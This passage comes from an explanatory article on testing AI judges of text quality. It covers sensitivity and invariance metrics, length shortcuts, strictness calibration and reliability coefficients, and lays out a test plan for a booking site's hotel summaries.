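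GPT-4, which Hu and colleagues tried on a fifth of the texts, was better at lowering the scores that should fall but worse at keeping the others unchanged. Prometheus, a smaller model trained specifically as a judge, did worst on both tests. In revised prompts, Hu and colleagues told the models to consider only the stated property, had them list the problems before scoring, had them check their own verdicts, and gave them the definitions of the other properties. Each change helped a little, but none worked in general.

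All three models are now old, and newer judges are steadier in at least one respect. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) added surface noise, such as odd punctuation and informal wording, to texts that AI judges had already assessed. A Llama model changed about 12% of its verdicts when the wording became informal, while a GPT model changed only about 2%. More recent or larger judges tended to be steadier. Because these edits shouldn't affect a verdict, the result doesn't show whether newer judges notice edits that should.

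### Holding still and moving

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that researchers have concentrated on the first half of the test. Many studies measure whether judges keep the same verdict when someone changes the length, layout or order of the texts. A judge that always gave the same verdict would pass that kind of test without tracking the property at all.

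They therefore measure two things. Let $J(x)$ be the judge's verdict on text $x$, and let $T$ be an edit. Invariance, $S$, is the share of harmless edits that leave the verdict unchanged. Sensitivity, $R$, is the share of edits that change the property and also change the verdict:

$$S = \Pr\bigl[J(x) = J(Tx)\bigr] \quad \text{for edits } T \text{ that preserve the property}$$

$$R = \Pr\bigl[J(x) \neq J(Tx)\bigr] \quad \text{for edits } T \text{ that change the property}$$

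Suppose the site's judge decides whether each summary is complete. The site rewords 100 summaries without changing the facts, and the judge keeps its verdict on 95, so $S = 0.95$. The site then removes one needed fact from each of 100 complete summaries, and the judge changes its verdict on 40, so $R = 0.40$. A judge that called every summary complete would score $S = 1$ and $R = 0$, while one that changed its verdict after any edit would score $S = 0$ and $R = 1$. Averaging $S$ and $R$ would give both of these useless judges 0.5, so Chen and colleagues report them separately.

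One study tested seven judges on whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Some edits widened a claim's scope, for example by changing "in this basin" to "in all basins". Others made the claim more confident, for example by deleting "may". Harmless edits changed the formatting, formality or clause order.

Three human annotators, rather than a language model, judged which edits counted. They compared each pair of sentences without knowing which one had been edited, and the researchers dropped any edit whose effect the annotators didn't confirm. In an early batch, the model that wrote the edits had padded sentences with phrases like "as is well known", which the researchers had intended as harmless filler. The annotators usually thought the padded sentence claimed more. They were right, because the evidence had never established that the finding was well known.

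A strict judge and a lenient one may differ in sensitivity only because their cut-offs differ. To compare judges fairly, Chen and colleagues had each one give a graded score, then chose the cut-offs so that every judge kept its verdict on at least 90% of the harmless edits. The seven judges then averaged $S = 0.945$ and $R = 0.319$, so they kept their verdicts on almost all harmless edits but missed about two out of three real changes. The best judge had a sensitivity of 0.56 and the worst 0.09. All seven were better at detecting a wider claim than a more confident one, with average sensitivities of 0.38 and 0.26.

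The figures for overclaiming don't carry over directly to hotel summaries. Deleting "may" is a subtle change, and a judge with a list of needed facts should detect a missing price much more easily. Most of the seven judges were also small or inexpensive models. The measured sensitivity may be somewhat too low as well, because a judge can detect a change too small to alter its verdict. But the result shows that a judge can be very stable while missing most of what it is supposed to detect.

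The formula for $R$ counts any change of verdict, including one in the wrong direction, so the site should also check that removing a fact lowers the completeness score. It should run the judge twice on unedited summaries, since a judge whose verdicts differ between identical runs will appear sensitive.

### Why agreement with people is not enough

The matrix shows that a judge with only a single overall impression of a text can still agree with people on every property. Agreement can also mislead in other ways.

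A judge may match human labels by using a shortcut. Chen and colleagues took four public data sets of response pairs, each labeled with the better response, and wrote a program that used only surface features, such as length and punctuation. It picked the preferred response in 55% to 67% of pairs, where guessing would get 50%. Its accuracy was 67.4% on MT-Bench, the data set with human votes. Another set, RewardBench, requires the better response to be no longer than the worse one, in an attempt to remove the influence of length. As a result, the shorter response was the right answer in 59.7% of pairs, so a judge could score above chance by preferring short texts.

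This weakens the human votes as evidence about the judge, but it doesn't prove them wrong, because people may have good reasons to prefer a longer or shorter answer. At the booking site, B's summary of the Hotel Linden is both shorter and more complete than A's. If that were typical, a judge that always picked the shorter text would agree with the raters about completeness. The site can check how often the raters chose the shorter summary, and the judge has to agree with them clearly more often than that.

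Correlations also don't show how strict a judge is. In Sunkavalli's audit, all 12 judges looked interchangeable because they correlated with the human scores at 0.47 to 0.56, but on a scale from 0 to 1,000, the most lenient averaged 30 points above the human scores and the strictest 189 points below. With a pass mark of 600, one inexpensive judge failed 56% of all the essays even though their human scores were high enough to pass. Adjusting the judge's scores with 100 human-scored essays cut this to 10%, but then 16% of the essays passed when they should have failed by the human scores. The site uses pass marks for grammaticality and appropriateness, so it has to compare the judge's pass rate with people's, as well as the rankings.

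People and LLM judges may also struggle with different texts. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, had 17 open-weight models rate the SummEval summaries. A case counted as hard if its ratings were far from what a statistical model predicted after allowing for the summary's quality and the raters' strictness. The LLMs' estimates of summary quality correlated moderately with people's (0.37), but the two groups agreed little on which cases were hard (0.15). The LLMs had more hard cases than people did on consistency with the article and fewer on coherence. Using only the larger LLMs and the expert raters raised the agreement on quality to 0.69 but left the agreement on hard cases just as weak.

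The booking site can't tell from a good average which summaries the judge can handle alone. If the judge's errors cluster in summaries of hotels with unusual cancellation terms, a person should keep checking those.

### What a reliability coefficient describes

A reliability coefficient estimates how much of the variation in a set of scores reflects real differences between the texts rather than noise. It runs from 0 to 1, and Xiao and colleagues mention 0.9 as the usual threshold for good reliability. They distinguish two questions that evaluators often confuse. Stability is whether a measure gives the same text the same score twice. Consistency is whether the systems' scores would be similar on other texts from the test set.

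Reliability limits how far two measures can agree. The highest correlation to expect between them is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If the site's raters had a reliability of 0.50 and its judge 0.90, the ceiling would be $\sqrt{0.50 \times 0.90} \approx 0.67$. A judge that correlated at 0.60 with the raters would then be close to the best result these ratings allow, and the site should improve the ratings before looking for faults in the judge. In the matrix, the reliabilities for grammaticality were 0.85 and 0.95, which gives a ceiling of 0.90, so noise doesn't explain why the judge's correlation was only 0.60.

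The coefficient also gives a margin of error. If the systems' scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma_X$ and the reliability is $\rho$, the typical error in one system's score is

$$\sigma_E = \sigma_X \sqrt{1 - \rho}$$

For METEOR, a metric that matches a text's words with those of a reference, Xiao and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.38 and a reliability of 0.966, which gives an error of 0.07. They advise ignoring gaps smaller than this between two systems. But each system's score has its own error, so if the errors are independent, the typical error in the gap is about 0.10.

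A reliability coefficient doesn't show whether a measure is right, and it may not even describe the measure. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had an AI judge mark short science answers against lists of ten claims. Zhu had built the answers, so the correct marks were known. The judge was wrong on 4.72% of the claims. KR-20, a common reliability coefficient for yes-or-no items, was 0.5223 when calculated from the judge's marks and 0.5231 when calculated from the correct marks, so the judge's errors barely changed it.

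An evaluator who read 0.52 as the judge's reliability would conclude that the judge was mediocre, but a perfect judge would have got the same number. KR-20 depends heavily on how much the answers differ. In Zhu's simulations, judges with the same error rate produced values from 0.01 to 0.68, depending only on whether the answers were nearly equal in quality or ranged from poor to excellent. If all of the site's summaries covered four of the six needed facts, KR-20 would be low however carefully the judge filled in the checklist.

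The same thing happens when evaluators compare similar systems, so a judge that easily tells a good system from a bad one may be unable to tell two good ones apart. *Ask Which, Not How Good* reports that once the comparison was limited to ten leading models, differences between systems accounted for only 1.9% to 4.2% of the variation in scores on three of four test sets.

Repeating a measurement doesn't make an inaccurate judge accurate. Most of the judges in Sunkavalli's audit were consistent enough after one run, and the rest after two. But on three of the four sets of English essays, the best judge came no closer to a trained rater than a second trained rater did.

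Zhu matches each question about a judge to the evidence that answers it. Adapted to the hotel summaries, the list looks like this:

| Question | Evidence that answers it |
|---|---|
| How often does the judge tick the right facts? | Comparison with correct ticks |
| Does it miss facts, or credit facts that aren't there? | Separate error rates for the two mistakes |
| Does the wording of the prompt matter? | Scores from several wordings of the same prompt |
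| Do the needed facts rank the summaries consistently? | KR-20 |

The two error rates were the most useful result in Zhu's own test. The judge accepted 10.4% of the claims that an answer didn't contain and rejected only 0.1% of those it did contain. A hotel judge with that bias would regularly credit A with facts it had left out.

### A test plan for the hotel summaries

The site wants to use an AI judge for its daily completeness checks. It could test the judge in about a week:

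1. Write down the pass marks first, for example that the judge must keep its verdict on 95% of harmless edits and notice 90% of removed facts.
2. Draw 100 summaries that nobody used when writing the definition or the prompt. Two people tick the needed facts separately and settle their disagreements. This gives the correct ticks.
3. Run the judge twice on the unedited summaries and compare its ticks with the correct ones. Count missed facts and wrongly credited facts separately.
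4. Make two edited versions of each summary. One keeps the facts but changes the order of the sentences, the wording or a spelling. The other removes or falsifies a needed fact, for example by changing "no lift" to "a lift". Someone who doesn't know which version is which confirms that the edits do what they should.
5. Have people and the judge also score grammaticality and plain tone, and put all three properties in a matrix.
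6. Check how well a simple rule based on length reproduces the human scores.

With 100 edits of each kind, the results are approximate. If the judge detects 90 of the 100 removed facts, its true sensitivity is plausibly between about 83% and 94%. This range is narrow enough to separate a good judge from a poor one.

The raters need testing too, since the site treats their scores as the standard. The site can add a few edited summaries to their normal batches without telling them. In the study by Hu and colleagues, people overlooked repetition even though their instructions told them to watch for it.

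### When a measure fails

The way a measure fails usually suggests where to look:

| Result | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| People disagree with each other | The definition leaves cases open | Return to the definition, rule on the disputed cases and pilot it again |
| The judge's scores for two properties move together, but people's don't | The judge has a halo | Score each property in a separate request; ask about single facts instead of a scale |
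| People's scores move together too | The texts lack contrast, or people can't separate the properties | Add texts that are good on one property and bad on the other |
| The judge misses removed facts | It judges the general impression | Give it the list of facts and ask for the words that state each one |
| Harmless edits change the verdict | It responds to style or noise | Find out which edits cause it, then try another prompt or model |
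| The judge ranks summaries as people do but fails too many | It is stricter than people | Adjust its scores with human-scored summaries |

If people can't separate two properties even on texts designed to make the difference obvious, the definitions may be at fault. Xiao and colleagues suggest revisiting whether the properties are distinct, and the site might decide to merge them. It should base that decision on what helps readers, since travellers may need to know about both properties even if they are hard to rate separately.

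After each repair, the site should test the judge on new summaries. If it rewrites the prompt until the judge passes on the same 100 texts, the prompt may work only on those texts.

Some measures will keep failing. The site can then have people score the property, report it as unmeasured, or keep the measure under a more accurate name. For example, a judge that gives one general impression could be a useful measure of overall appeal, if the site tests it for that and stops calling the result completeness.

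A pass may no longer hold after a company replaces the model behind an AI judge. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and the strictness of the scores shifted every time, once by 133 points out of 1,000. Rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays detected four of the five shifts, but detecting the smallest took about 100. The site can keep its 100 summaries with their correct ticks and test the judge on them again whenever the model changes.
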